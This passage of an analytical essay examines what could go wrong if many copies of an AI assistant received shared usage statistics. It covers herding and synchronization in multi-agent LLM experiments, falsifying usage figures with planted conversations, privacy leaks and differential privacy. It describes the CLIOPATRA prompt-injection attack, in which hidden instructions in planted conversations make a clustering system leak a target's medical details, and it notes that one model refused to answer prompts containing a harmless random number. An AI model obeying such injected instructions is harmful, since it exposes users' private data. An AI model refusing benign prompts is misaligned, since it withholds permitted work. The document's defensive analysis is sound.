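Low users who saw only the figures began to use more. They outnumbered the high users, so their increase nearly cancelled out the high users' savings, and the average saving among all households that got the plain report was about 0.05 kWh per day. With the faces it was about 0.6 kWh. Some of these changes may not have been caused by the reports, because unusually high or low readings tend to drift back towards the average and every household got a report. That drift should affect low users equally with or without a smile, so comparing those two groups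 is fairer. The gap between them could be chance in the first week, but it was wider over the following three weeks, when use rose by 0.98 kWh with the plain report and 0.10 kWh with the smile.

Telling the official about the pattern is therefore riskier than its place near the top of the table of responses suggests. If she has always read every letter, learning that most towns no longer do may make her feel free to stop. If she says she has read all 43, the assistant would do better to leave out the national figure and draw on her reading, for example by asking whether the summary matches her impression of the letters.

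## What happens when every instance receives the same signal

A note about planning consultations would reach thousands of instances in the same week, nearly all of them copies of one model. If the note makes the assistant in Dunmere more cautious, it will probably make the others more cautious too, and the effect on the country depends on what they all do. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a group of AI agents (language models that choose actions in a simulated setting) all read the same message before acting.

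### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated a daily commute. Fifty agents, each a separate call to OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini, chose simultaneously between two identical roads. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on it, so everyone's trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 minutes if they all took the same road. Each agent knew the rules, its own trips over the last five days and whatever that day's broadcast contained, and the prompt told it to consider how others might react to the same information. The researchers compared four broadcasts, with ten 60-day runs for each.

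| Daily broadcast | Share choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Travel time | Excess from a biased average | Excess from variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min | 34 min | 0.1 min |
| Both roads' travel times from the day before | 69% | 71 min | about 6 min | about 5 min |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 64 min | 0.4 min | 4 min |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 4% | 95 min | about 34 min | very little |

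With no broadcast, nearly every agent changed roads every morning, so the crowd moved from one road to the other. With the plain tip, the agents split almost evenly between the roads. When the researchers added one sentence of warning, about 96% of the agents crowded onto the same road and stayed there. An agent on that road travelled for about 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 if it alone had switched, but hardly any did. All ten runs were still stuck when the researchers extended them to day 100. In one run, 89% of the reasons agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

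The last two columns of the table come from a formula that follows from the travel times. Let $f$ be the share of agents who choose the previously emptier road on a given day, and $\bar f$ its average over a run. The mean travel time is then

$$T = 60 + 160\left[\left(\bar f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets measures a biased average response, in which the agents lean the same way every day. The second measures variation over time. If 80% of agents chose the emptier road one day and 20% the next, the average would be a perfect 50%, but the swings would still add 14.4 minutes to the trip. (The travel times in the table are medians and the excess figures are averages, so the rows don't add up exactly.)

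Without a broadcast, the traffic swings wildly because the agents consistently follow one rule, which is to take yesterday's emptier road. Almost all of the excess comes from that rule rather than from variation in their behavior. A developer whose instances all lurched from one answer to another would need to know whether the cause was bias or variation, because a biased response calls for a different message, whereas real variation calls for slower or less synchronized updates.

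Other models reacted in the same direction but less strongly. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash already tended to avoid the emptier road when they got the plain tip, and the warning lowered the share choosing it from about 25% to 13%. Their travel times rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes, partly because their choices also became steadier, offsetting some of the added bias. Neither model got stuck on one road. When GPT-5.4 mini worked through intermediate steps before answering, travel times under the warning were 70 to 75 minutes instead of about 92. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck under the plain tip as well. The warning therefore seems to push most models the same way, but the damage depends on the model and its settings.

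People handled the same game much better. In twelve groups of 20 human participants, trips averaged about 62 minutes whether the group received travel times or the tip and warning, roughly the average if everyone had chosen a road by coin flip. Throughout the session, some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it. The agents had no such differences to balance their choices. Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents, all under the tip and warning.

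| GPT agents among 20 commuters | Everyone | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |

People learned to take the road that the agents avoided. This kept the overall average trip time down, but the agents had longer trips. In real life, those longer trips could fall on people who had delegated their choice to an agent. The comparison between people and agents isn't exact, since the people earned a bonus for short trips and played at a different time.

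### Where a town hall resembles a road

A structural judgment has several features of this game. The harm depends on a total that no participant controls, the participants decide without seeing each other's choices, and they may all receive the same information about the total. The resemblance is closest when the response uses up a limited resource. For example, assistants across Dunmere's county might learn that the planning office's inbox is overloaded and all suggest that residents phone instead. The phone line would jam and the inbox would empty, and after seeing the next month's figures, the assistants would all send residents back to email.

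But the offer to pick out five letters for an official to read doesn't get worse when other assistants make it. If it is a good offer in each of 4,000 towns, copies of one model do nothing wrong by all making it. Refusals are different, because thousands of councils would lose help in the same week. The agents on the roads were also trying to shorten their own trips, whereas an instance making a structural judgment is supposed to care about the overall result. They felt the congestion the same day, whereas the instance in Dunmere never finds out what happened to the letters. It therefore has even less chance of correcting a bad response than the agents, who had 100 days of feedback and mostly ignored it.

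*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested more directly when shared information does harm. Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, played six games over 20 rounds while the researchers varied how many of the others' past actions each copy could see. More information tended to help or make no difference in the three games where an agent's own interest roughly matched the group's. It tended to do harm in the three games with free-riding or crowding. In one of these, where agents decided how much to contribute to a common fund, the group did best with no information about individual members. Ilami and Heydari suggest that seeing others' actions spreads whatever the group is already doing, good or bad. Six games and one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation fits the road experiment. It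 also makes it useful for a developer to ask first what behavior instances would copy if the note led them to copy each other more closely.

### Correct evidence, idle capacity

The road warning was a self-defeating forecast, but in a later experiment every agent received true evidence. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each to run on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, after which it could do six jobs per round, while Server B could do two. The status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as down.

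Without an explanation of how A might recover, agents that had used only B never tried A in 1,152 decisions. The researchers then staged a situation in which one job had already succeeded at A, with nine jobs and one round left. All nine agents received a record of the success. The ideal split would finish eight jobs, but if all nine agents chose A, only six jobs would finish and B would go unused. If each agent independently chose A with 74% probability, an average of 7.40 jobs would finish.

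None of the five models reached that figure. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to A and finished about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned towards the smaller server and finished 4.88. Each agent that chose A had read the evidence correctly, but all nine agents had the same prompt and the same tendencies, and nothing in the prompt gave any particular agent a reason to choose B. Telling them that nine agents were competing didn't help, and Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time.

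Different random numbers did help two of the models. The researchers put a number between 0 and 1 in each prompt, with no instruction about its use. When all nine agents in a group had the same number, GPT-6.1 Sol finished 5.12 jobs, fewer than the 6.00 it finished with no number. When the nine numbers differed, it finished 7.25. Gemini went from 5.50 to 7.25. The researchers used the same prompts in both conditions and changed only how they grouped the agents. The overall share of jobs sent to A barely changed. Sol seemed to apply a cut-off to the number. In an earlier test, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7, but usually did when it was higher. Different numbers therefore split the agents between A and B, while a shared number sent most of a group to the same option. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers, Luna almost ignored them, and in a separate test Claude Opus 5.5 refused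 to answer a third of the prompts that contained one.

Telling instances to act at random does not reliably make their choices independent. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), also by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, groups of four agents tried to get a third of their members to take part in a task. When the agents shared an identification code, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous about 90% of the time, compared with roughly 20% expected by chance. When each agent was told to take part with probability 1/3, independently of the others, 61% and 69% of groups, respectively, were still unanimous. But when every agent got its own random number, the models took part exactly when the number was below a third, in all 768 answers. A developer that wants only some instances to respond should therefore make the random selection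 in its own software. It should also check the note for anything that could act as a shared code, such as a serial number.

Joint responses matter most when there is little margin for error. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for a resource with room for one to six of them. Each used one of six very small language models to forecast demand from recent attendance, and an outside program turned the forecast into a probability of trying for the resource. In more sophisticated versions, agents could also learn to follow or defy their forecasts, and could form groups with similarly disposed agents. Independent coin flips caused the fewest overloads when the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents. With room for more than half, the mixed populations of learning agents did best and almost never overloaded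 the resource.

This is weaker evidence against intelligence than the title implies, because Johnson set the coin flips to the ideal rate in advance, and a simple device would not have that rate. The group explanation is more useful. A group that moves as one contributes the square of its size to the variance in demand. Seven agents acting together contribute 49, groups of three, three and one contribute 19, and seven agents acting independently contribute 7. Splitting a large population into smaller groups can therefore make total demand much steadier, even if each group still moves as one.

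Unanimity was sometimes harmless in the server experiment. When only six jobs were left, or the agents had a second round, all could go to A and every job still finished. Before trying to spread its instances' responses, a developer should work out whether a unanimous response would exhaust any limited resource.

### Four ways to soften a joint response

One option is to inform only a fraction of the instances. Ezaki and colleagues tried this in groups of 20 commuter agents, giving some the tip and warning and the rest yesterday's travel times. Typical trips took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with 5 warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. About 70% of agents with travel times chose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those with the warning, so warning 30% of a group should put roughly half of it on that road (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% ≈ 50%). The real groups were somewhat less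 balanced than this predicts, but warning a minority clearly worked better than warning all or none.

The right fraction depends on how the model reacts, so a developer would have to measure it again for every new version. Informing only some instances also has the same drawback as deciding by coin toss, since similar towns would get different help for no good reason. A staged introduction is easier to defend because every town eventually gets the note, and developers can measure its effect by comparing the towns that have it with those still waiting. It also limits the damage if the note is wrong.

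Varying the message is another way to keep agents from all making the same choice, and the server experiment supports it for some models. Across their studies, the researchers found that additions common to all agents kept them acting alike, while the additions that helped differed from agent to agent. For town halls, the most defensible way to vary the message is to use real differences between them. A note could give a parish council the figure for parish councils and a large city the figure for large cities, which would avoid both deception and randomization.

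Changing only the wording is riskier. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), again by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, agents on a circle read a description of where the others were, then moved forward, back or not at all. Groups of GPT-5.4 mini synchronized in all 12 runs when they read a short numerical summary, and in none when they read a histogram of how many agents were in each part of the circle. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse when each move was larger. Even adding irrelevant text around identical numbers changed GPT's choices. Varying the format might therefore split instances into groups that respond differently, but a developer couldn't predict how each group would respond without testing.

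The right amount of detail may also depend on the model. In the simulated markets of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), moving from coarse to full information about other traders lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum and raised GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. A developer that serves both models might need to send Sol only "about 1 in 10,000" and Luna the full note with its margin of error.

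Delay has less support as a remedy. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests delaying disclosure of overall positions to counter herding in prediction markets, but doesn't test it. Ilami and Heydari varied the timing of information, but the effects disappeared once they corrected for the number of comparisons. In the server experiment, delay hid the recovery. There is also reason to doubt that delay would help, because instances that all receive the same old figure at the same moment are just as synchronized as before and less well informed. If they all refused whenever last month's figure was above a limit and agreed whenever it was below, they could alternate between refusing and agreeing indefinitely.

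Staggering the updates makes more sense, since only some instances would then change their behaviour at a time, but none of these studies tested that. A delay is still useful for checking the figures before release, which matters if somebody is trying to falsify them.

The strongest case is for testing a signal on whole populations before releasing it. On the roads, avoiding a crowd was sensible for any one agent, so a test of one answer would have missed most of what went wrong. For the Dunmere note, a developer could write several thousand realistic requests from invented officials, run them with the note attached, and use the answers to calculate the figure in the next month's note. After repeating this for a simulated year, the developer could measure the average rate of offers, how much the rate varied from month to month, and how often two instances gave the same answer to similar requests.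 GPT-6 Luna's behaviour under the plain tip is a good reason to repeat the test for each new model.

Such a trial can't show how officials would adapt. In the mixed groups on the roads, people gradually learned what the agents did and took advantage of it. Officials who found that a phrase prevented the offer of letters might share it with colleagues. A developer would therefore also need a trial with real people, perhaps in a few volunteer councils.

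### What a false figure would cost

People have an incentive to falsify a signal that influences every instance. A company that sells automatic replies to councils might want the practice to look rare, and a campaign group might want it to look widespread. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), every agent received eight pieces of false commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. AI agents had previously helped to keep prices near their true value, but now they traded against it. Because they had all read the same commentary, they all made the same error, and adding more agents increased the distortion.

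The simplest way to falsify a usage figure is to hold fake conversations. Suppose a developer counts $N$ genuine conversations, of which a share $s_0$ concern some task. To raise the share to $s_1$, an attacker needs

$$x = \frac{N(s_1 - s_0)}{1 - s_1}$$

planted conversations about that task. With 10 million genuine conversations, it takes about 103,000 to lift a common task from 2% to 3%, but only about 9,000 to lift a rare one from 0.01% to 0.1%. The second attack makes the task look ten times as common, and over four weeks it requires only about 320 fake conversations a day. Consultation summaries, at 1 in 10,000 in the sample note, are the kind of task it suits. (That note covered 600 million conversations, so the same attack would take about 540,000. A figure for a single region or type of council would be much easier to change.)

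Making a common task look rare by adding conversations is harder, because the attacker has to increase the total. Cutting a task's share from 2% to 1% would take another 10 million conversations about something else. The company selling automatic replies would do better to word its requests so that the analysis doesn't recognize them, or to send them through a product the statistics leave out.

An attacker may not need a large usage figure. In a simulated news feed described in *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), agents were more likely to endorse an item if it had any likes, but additional likes had no systematic effect. If instances react to usage figures in this way, pushing a task just above the minimum size for inclusion in the usage feed could be enough.

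Anthropic considered planted conversations in the threat model it published with its 2026 pilot, including ones meant to extract private facts about a target. It judged such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, partly because the company reveals the dates of the sampled conversations only after a study is over, so the attacker doesn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers are asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample, form a cluster above the minimum size, and pass automated and human review.

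That judgment is reasonable for a one-time study. With a continuous feed, the developer would repeat the same questions every week, so an attack would always fall within a sampling period, and the attacker would soon learn what the developer was counting. The attacker could also see the result, by reading the published note or asking the assistant about it, and adjust the next batch. The attacker would also gain more, because the figure would change what assistants do, not just what a research paper reports.

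Random sampling offers little protection against this attack. It selects planted and genuine conversations at the same rate, so a sample of 250,000 would contain about 225 fake consultation requests and 25 real ones. A minimum cluster size doesn't stop an attacker who wants the cluster to be large. Reviewers would catch crude copies, but a language model can write 9,000 different letters, each about a different playing field.

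A developer could restore some of the lost secrecy by sampling three randomly chosen days a month and naming them only afterwards. The attacker would then have to plant fake conversations all month. With 10 million conversations on the sampled days, the smaller attack would need about 90,000 fake conversations instead of about 9,000. The developer could still publish the questions and the figures.

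Limiting each account's influence would help more. Suppose the attacker has 100 accounts and plants 90 conversations from each. If the developer counts at most one consultation request per account, the attack adds 100 to a true count of about 1,000, raising the share from 0.01% to 0.011%. Reaching 0.1% would then require about 9,000 accounts. If the developer counted only paying customers, at a hypothetical $20 a month, those accounts would cost $180,000, but the figures would exclude anyone on a free plan. Counting accounts would also solve an older problem with the Dunmere note, since an official who opens 43 conversations for 43 letters would count once.

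The attacker can still buy stolen accounts, or build up the numbers slowly enough to resemble a real trend. So staff should investigate any figure that changes quickly, and compare slow changes with a source outside the conversations, such as a survey of councils. When a figure fails such a check, withdrawing it would be safer than sending it out with a warning, because the commuter example shows how badly a warning can go.

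### Figures that reflect earlier answers

A usage figure can also mislead without an attacker, because the instances help to produce it. Suppose assistants begin offering officials letters to read in January. Some officials find this tiresome and switch to a rival, while others start asking for the summary and the replies in separate conversations, so the analysis no longer counts them as one task. In March the figure for consultation requests falls. Instances take this as a sign that the practice is fading and make fewer offers, although just as many letters go unread as before.

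*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop of this sort with 13 models and 48 newly generated songs, which the models knew only by title and lyrics. Agents took turns to pick four songs and decide which to recommend. In one version each agent judged independently, and in the others it could see how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents. When agents could see these counts, their recommendations differed greatly from the independent ones, and different songs became popular in parallel runs of the same model. The first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to the independent agents did.

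When only the counts were visible, the models departed from independent judgment about nine times as far as people had in a similar experiment with real music, though the tasks differed too much for an exact comparison. The more capable models were less affected, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were also listed in order of popularity. A developer's feed would update every week or month instead of after each choice, but it would have the same basic loop if it counted what the assistants did.

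The speed of updating matters in theory as well. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who are trying to estimate a fixed quantity. Each starts with a rough estimate of their own and then repeatedly averages it with the estimates of people they listen to. An AI system collects everyone's current estimates, forms a weighted average $m$, and reports a figure $a$ back to them:

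$$a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\,m(t)$$

A value of $\rho$ close to 1 means that the reported figure changes slowly. Suppose two people start with estimates of 40 and 80, so that the best combined estimate is 60. The first gives the second's opinion a weight of 10%, and the second gives the first's a weight of 30%. On their own, they settle on 50, because the first person is less easily swayed and so has more influence. If a system that weights both equally is added, and each person relies on it for a fifth of their estimate, they settle on 53.8 with fast updating ($\rho$ = 0.2) and 59.3 with slow updating ($\rho$ = 0.98). The slow system's figure stays close to its first reading, taken before the two people had influenced each other, while the fast system soon averages opinions that the first person and the system itself have already shaped.

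Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general result about systems that must work in many social networks whose exact structure is unknown. Some range of weights improves people's estimates in all of these networks if the system updates slowly enough, but no such range exists if it updates too fast. They also find that several local systems, each drawing on the people who know about one topic, improve learning in every case they consider, and that replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one topic.

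For a usage feed, this favours infrequent updates and separate figures for each kind of public body. But in the model the quantity never changes and no new evidence arrives after the start, so a slow system can't fall behind. The share of officials who leave letters unread, by contrast, could change a good deal in a year. Quarterly figures might be a sensible compromise for a practice that spreads slowly.

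Early wording can persist in a similar way. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's test systems began leaving notes for each other on small German wikis. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that the agents tended to copy whichever form was already on the page, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test, so the first to write set the convention for later ones. If the model that titles clusters could see last month's titles, an early choice such as "Deflect citizens' objections with automated replies" might stay in the feed long after anyone had checked whether it was fair.

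A developer can break part of the loop by counting only what users ask for in their first message, before the assistant has replied. It should also record the model and guideline in use, so that staff can see whether a figure changed on the day the assistant's behaviour did. The most informative precaution is a comparison group, a random set of accounts whose instances never receive the note. If consultation requests fell by a third among accounts with the note and stayed level among the rest, the note would be the likely cause, and the developer shouldn't give instances the lower figure as evidence that the practice was declining. Even this comparison would weaken over time, as officials moved between councils and told each other what the assistant had suggested.

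## Whether the signal would expose users

A small group of staff sees Anthropic's internal statistics, and the company's published studies reach mostly researchers and journalists. If a population figure were in Claude's context, anyone with an account could ask what it was, where it came from and how it had changed, and Claude would usually answer.

Some of those people would already know enough to work out whom the signal describes. If it said that one official in a certain county used AI to answer objections, her colleagues in Dunmere may know that the town held the county's only consultation that month and that she handled it. They would then learn that she used AI to do so. A researcher without that knowledge would learn nothing about any particular person. The instance can't repeat names or letters it never received, but it might guess which town a figure refers to, and a user could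 take the guess for a fact.

### What successive figures give away

Two totals can reveal something that neither reveals alone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

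A feed would produce pairs like this every week. Suppose it reported an exact four-week total for Dunmere's county every Monday and left out any total below 50. The total is 214 for weeks 1 to 4 and 215 for weeks 2 to 5. Both are well above the minimum, but their difference shows that week 5 had one more conversation than week 1. If week 1 was a holiday and had no conversations, week 5 had exactly one. A single user who recorded the totals could work this out, and so could an assistant with access to old versions of the note.

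Percentages can have the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium. The system suppresses the remaining category because it is too small, but a reader can infer that the one missing conversation had high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals a fact about an identifiable person or small group.

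Anthropic doesn't think an attacker could learn much about users by combining its published studies, because each uses a separate random sample and covers different dates. It would reconsider if it ran several studies on the same sample or supported research over time. A feed is research over time, since it repeats the same analysis on largely the same people every week.

### Planted conversations and leaky descriptions

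A cluster's written description can repeat something from a conversation. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed how an outsider could cause this deliberately. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that the system puts them in the same cluster. Hidden instructions in the planted conversations lead the system's models to include a private detail about the target in the description, which the attacker then reads.

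The researchers attacked a copy of the system on their own machines. They wrote 100 synthetic medical conversations and added them one at a time to 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn which disease the conversation mentioned. In the version below, the attacker guessed only when a published description seemed to contain the answer.

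| Models used in the copy | Guesses, out of 100 targets | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65 | 64 |
| Llama | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma | 19 | 19 |
| Claude | 17 | 17 |

Annamalai and colleagues' headline result, shown in the top row, is that the attack recovers the medical history in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision. Anthropic wrote its prompts for Claude, so the bottom row is closer to the real system. The attack also weakened as the dataset grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26 targets with 1,000 chats in the dataset, 8 with 10,000 and 2 with 100,000. Two correct guesses are weak evidence of perfect precision, especially since an attacker using background knowledge alone would have been right about half the time in such cases. The system would still have failed to protect those two people's medical histories.

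The built-in privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the researchers had correctly extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them its top score, on the grounds that age, gender and a common illness don't identify anybody. That reasoning fails if the minimum cluster size is 50 and the attacker planted 49 of the conversations, because the description can then refer to only one real person. It would be reasonable for an ordinary cluster, since thousands of people fit the description "a 47-year-old man with lung cancer".

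Differential privacy protected users better, even at a very weak setting. Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack against a version of Google's Urania with an epsilon of 25, far above the values normally recommended. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's guesses were right, compared with 100% against the copy of Anthropic's tool. The added noise sometimes made the system name a disease that nobody in the cluster had, so the attacker could no longer trust the system's output. In *Research highlight*, a blog post about the attack, Ted recalls thinking that differential privacy might have been overkill for Anthropic's tool when nobody had yet demonstrated a real-world risk.

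Descriptions can also leak without an attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted traceable strings, such as made-up email addresses, in about 60% of them. A simple program grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and described each by quoting examples from it. Planted strings appeared in the published descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Mehta then dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. This reduced the leaks to zero and left 32 clusters to publish.

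The experiment's design nearly guarantees both results, because descriptions that quote conversations will repeat what is in them, and a filter built to match the format of the planted strings will find them. Anthropic's tool paraphrases rather than quotes, so the 96% leak rate is weak evidence about how much it would leak. The experiment is more useful as a warning about the filter, which would remove Mrs Hale's email address but not "a mother on Mill Lane whose son has asthma".

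The simplest response to both studies is for a feed to leave out the descriptions and give only counts in fixed categories, which contain no text that could repeat a secret. But an attacker who plants 49 conversations in a category with a minimum of 50 can tell whether anyone else was in it by checking whether it appears. OpenAI sorts chats into predefined categories and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that these statistics could still be open to such attacks, though they haven't tried one and think open-ended data extraction is unlikely against a system like that.

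### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic commissioned its own test before it released the data from the 2026 pilot. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits, the clusters it planned to publish and a threat model, which lists the harms and attackers a system should withstand. It asked them to identify a user or cause any other harm on the list. Those harms included learning a sensitive fact about a recognizable person or small group, such as the members of one local congregation, and linking an organization to something it hadn't made public.

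They identified no one, but they linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source programming project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It plans to change how the tool writes descriptions, raise the minimum cluster size, and run the same linking test on future releases.

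The audit is good evidence that a capable stranger couldn't identify people from that release. *CLIOPATRA* tested a different attacker, so the two results are compatible. The Imperial team read finished clusters from conversations held in April and May, so it couldn't plant anything in them. It also examined a single release rather than a series.

A failed search is limited evidence in any case. Woodway Assurance (2026), which Google hired to test the privacy of search data, ran a much larger search targeting 98,501 people. Its testers found the records of about 93 of them (0.094%), at an average cost of €105 each. Woodway concludes that such tests reveal weaknesses but cannot by themselves show that the risk is low for everyone. Its testers also had an easier job because they were searching individual records.

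In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals after removing identifying details. Li (2026) then used widely available language models to match interviews to the people who had given them. The people exposed were scientists, according to Northeastern University (2026), where Li works. A model can search for the many details an interview contains about one person, but a count contains no such details.

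Anthropic argues that the practical obstacles described earlier, such as secret sampling dates, protect against planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the company's new programme for outside researchers weakens these obstacles, because a researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's questions. They add that privacy then depends mainly on the difficulty of planting enough conversations, possibly millions, and cite Anthropic's September 2026 threat report as evidence that malicious actors already operate on this scale. They think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical today.

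Random sampling is a strong obstacle to an attacker in a single study but a weaker one in a feed. Suppose the system samples one conversation in 150, as in the note about consultations. An attacker would need to plant about 7,350 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and there would be only a 0.7% chance that the target's conversation was sampled too. But if the target discusses an illness with Claude once a week and the feed draws a new sample each week, there is a 29% chance that at least one of those conversations is sampled within a year. The attacker would have to plant about 380,000 conversations over that year. That is a lot of effort to learn about one person's illness, but it might be worthwhile if the person is a head of government.

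The EDPB's draft warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, because motivation is hard to assess and may change. It does allow a company to weigh the effort of an attack against the value of what the attacker would learn. It also predicts that AI will make re-identification easier.

### A year of weekly counts

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on what an attacker knows or plants. For a feed, the privacy budget has to cover every release in a year. The usual method for counts is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and rarely gives large values. The standard deviation of this noise, a measure of how far it typically moves the count, is

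$$\sigma = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{k\,m}{\varepsilon}$$

where $k$ is the number of releases in a year, $m$ is the largest number of categories in which one person can count in each release, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget for the year. With 52 weekly releases, a budget of 1 and each person counted once a week in one category, $\sigma$ is about 74. The table compares this with less frequent releases.

| Releases | Epsilon for each | Typical noise | In a count of 500 | In a count of 50,000 |
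|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.019 | 74 | 15% | 0.15% |
| Monthly | 0.083 | 17 | 3.4% | 0.03% |
| Quarterly | 0.25 | 5.7 | 1.1% | 0.01% |

In the earlier county example, noise of 74 would hide the difference between 214 and 215, but it would also make the county figure nearly useless, because 214 could easily appear as 140 or 290. Any county figure accurate enough to show a real change of a few conversations is also accurate enough to expose those conversations.

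The noise affects trends more than totals. The difference between two weekly counts contains noise from both, so its typical error is about 104. For a practice with 500 users, an apparent rise of 20% from one week to the next could easily be due to chance. If the practice grew by 10% every week, the growth would stand out after about four weeks. For a practice with 50,000 users, a change of 1% would be visible immediately.

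The signals that remain are therefore national or regional figures for common practices, in categories that staff set in advance. "Requests to summarize objections have doubled since last year" would qualify if tens of thousands of people make such requests. A figure for parish councils in one county would not, and neither would the first few dozen cases of something new. Structural effects are by definition large, so this restriction suits the proposal fairly well. But a developer would learn about a harmful practice only after it had spread, when it may be harder to reverse.

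Four details could undo the guarantee or the usefulness of the figures:

- If each person can count in ten categories a week, the typical noise rises from 74 to 735. A feed on 1,000 subjects would have to limit how many of them any one user can affect.
- If a database added fresh noise each time an instance asked, 10,000 users could average their answers and reduce the error from 74 to less than 1. The developer has to draw the noise once and give every instance the same number.
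- A yearly budget builds up. After five years, a regular user's total epsilon would be 5, which offers little protection in the worst case.
- The system has to count people, not conversations, because noise designed to hide one conversation would not hide a frequent user.

These figures assume that the developer counts every user. If it sampled one in 150, the 15,000 or so weekly conversations behind the consultation note would shrink to about 100, and noise of 74 would make that count useless. But sampling also gives some protection, because most people aren't in the data. By the formula used earlier for Google's image study, noise of only about 1 on the sampled count would satisfy the same weekly budget, as long as nobody could find out who was in the sample. Sampling error, at about 10, would then be much larger than the privacy noise. Some practices would still be too rare to measure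 reliably, since 500 users a week would leave only three or four cases in the sample.

### When EU law treats a count as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. The EDPB's draft sets out three tests for telling them apart, and Anthropic used the same tests in its threat model. The board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and, according to its consultation page, took comments until 30 October. No final version seems to have appeared, so the details could change.

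| Test | What it requires | A figure that would pass | Data that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of details is unique to one person | A national total for requests about objections | A table row for a single request, with its county, week and number of letters |
| No linkage | Nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere | The same total | Rows that a colleague could match to the council's calendar |
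| No inference | The data support no specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual | A national rate of unread letters | A report that all twelve planning officials in a county used AI |

Data that pass all three tests are anonymous, but failing one means only that the data need further analysis, which may still show they are anonymous. The chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero.

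The answer can also depend on who holds the data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a table of patients' diagnoses under strict security. It can leave the patients' friends and relatives out of its assessment because they are extremely unlikely to obtain the table. But a developer whose assistant recites figures to the public would have to assume that the official's colleagues, a local journalist and Mrs Hale's neighbours could all see the note.

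An anonymous result doesn't make the data behind it anonymous. To count each person once a week, the developer has to know which conversations come from the same account. Keeping such records is risky. In October 2026, Italy's privacy regulator announced a €7 million fine for IQVIA, a health data company. Legal 500's *How Anonymous Is Anonymous Enough?* (2026) reports that IQVIA had treated records of about a million patients as anonymous, although each patient had a permanent code that connected years of diagnoses and prescriptions. The regulator held that the code made it possible to single patients out. A developer would do better to delete the link between account and category immediately after each count.

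The counting also needs a legal basis, because a model has to read personal data to do it. The letters in Dunmere mention that Mrs Hale's son has asthma. Health data get extra protection under the GDPR, and neither she nor her son agreed to anything with Anthropic. The people users write about can't change the users' settings or choose another assistant for them.

### Statistics and decisions about one person

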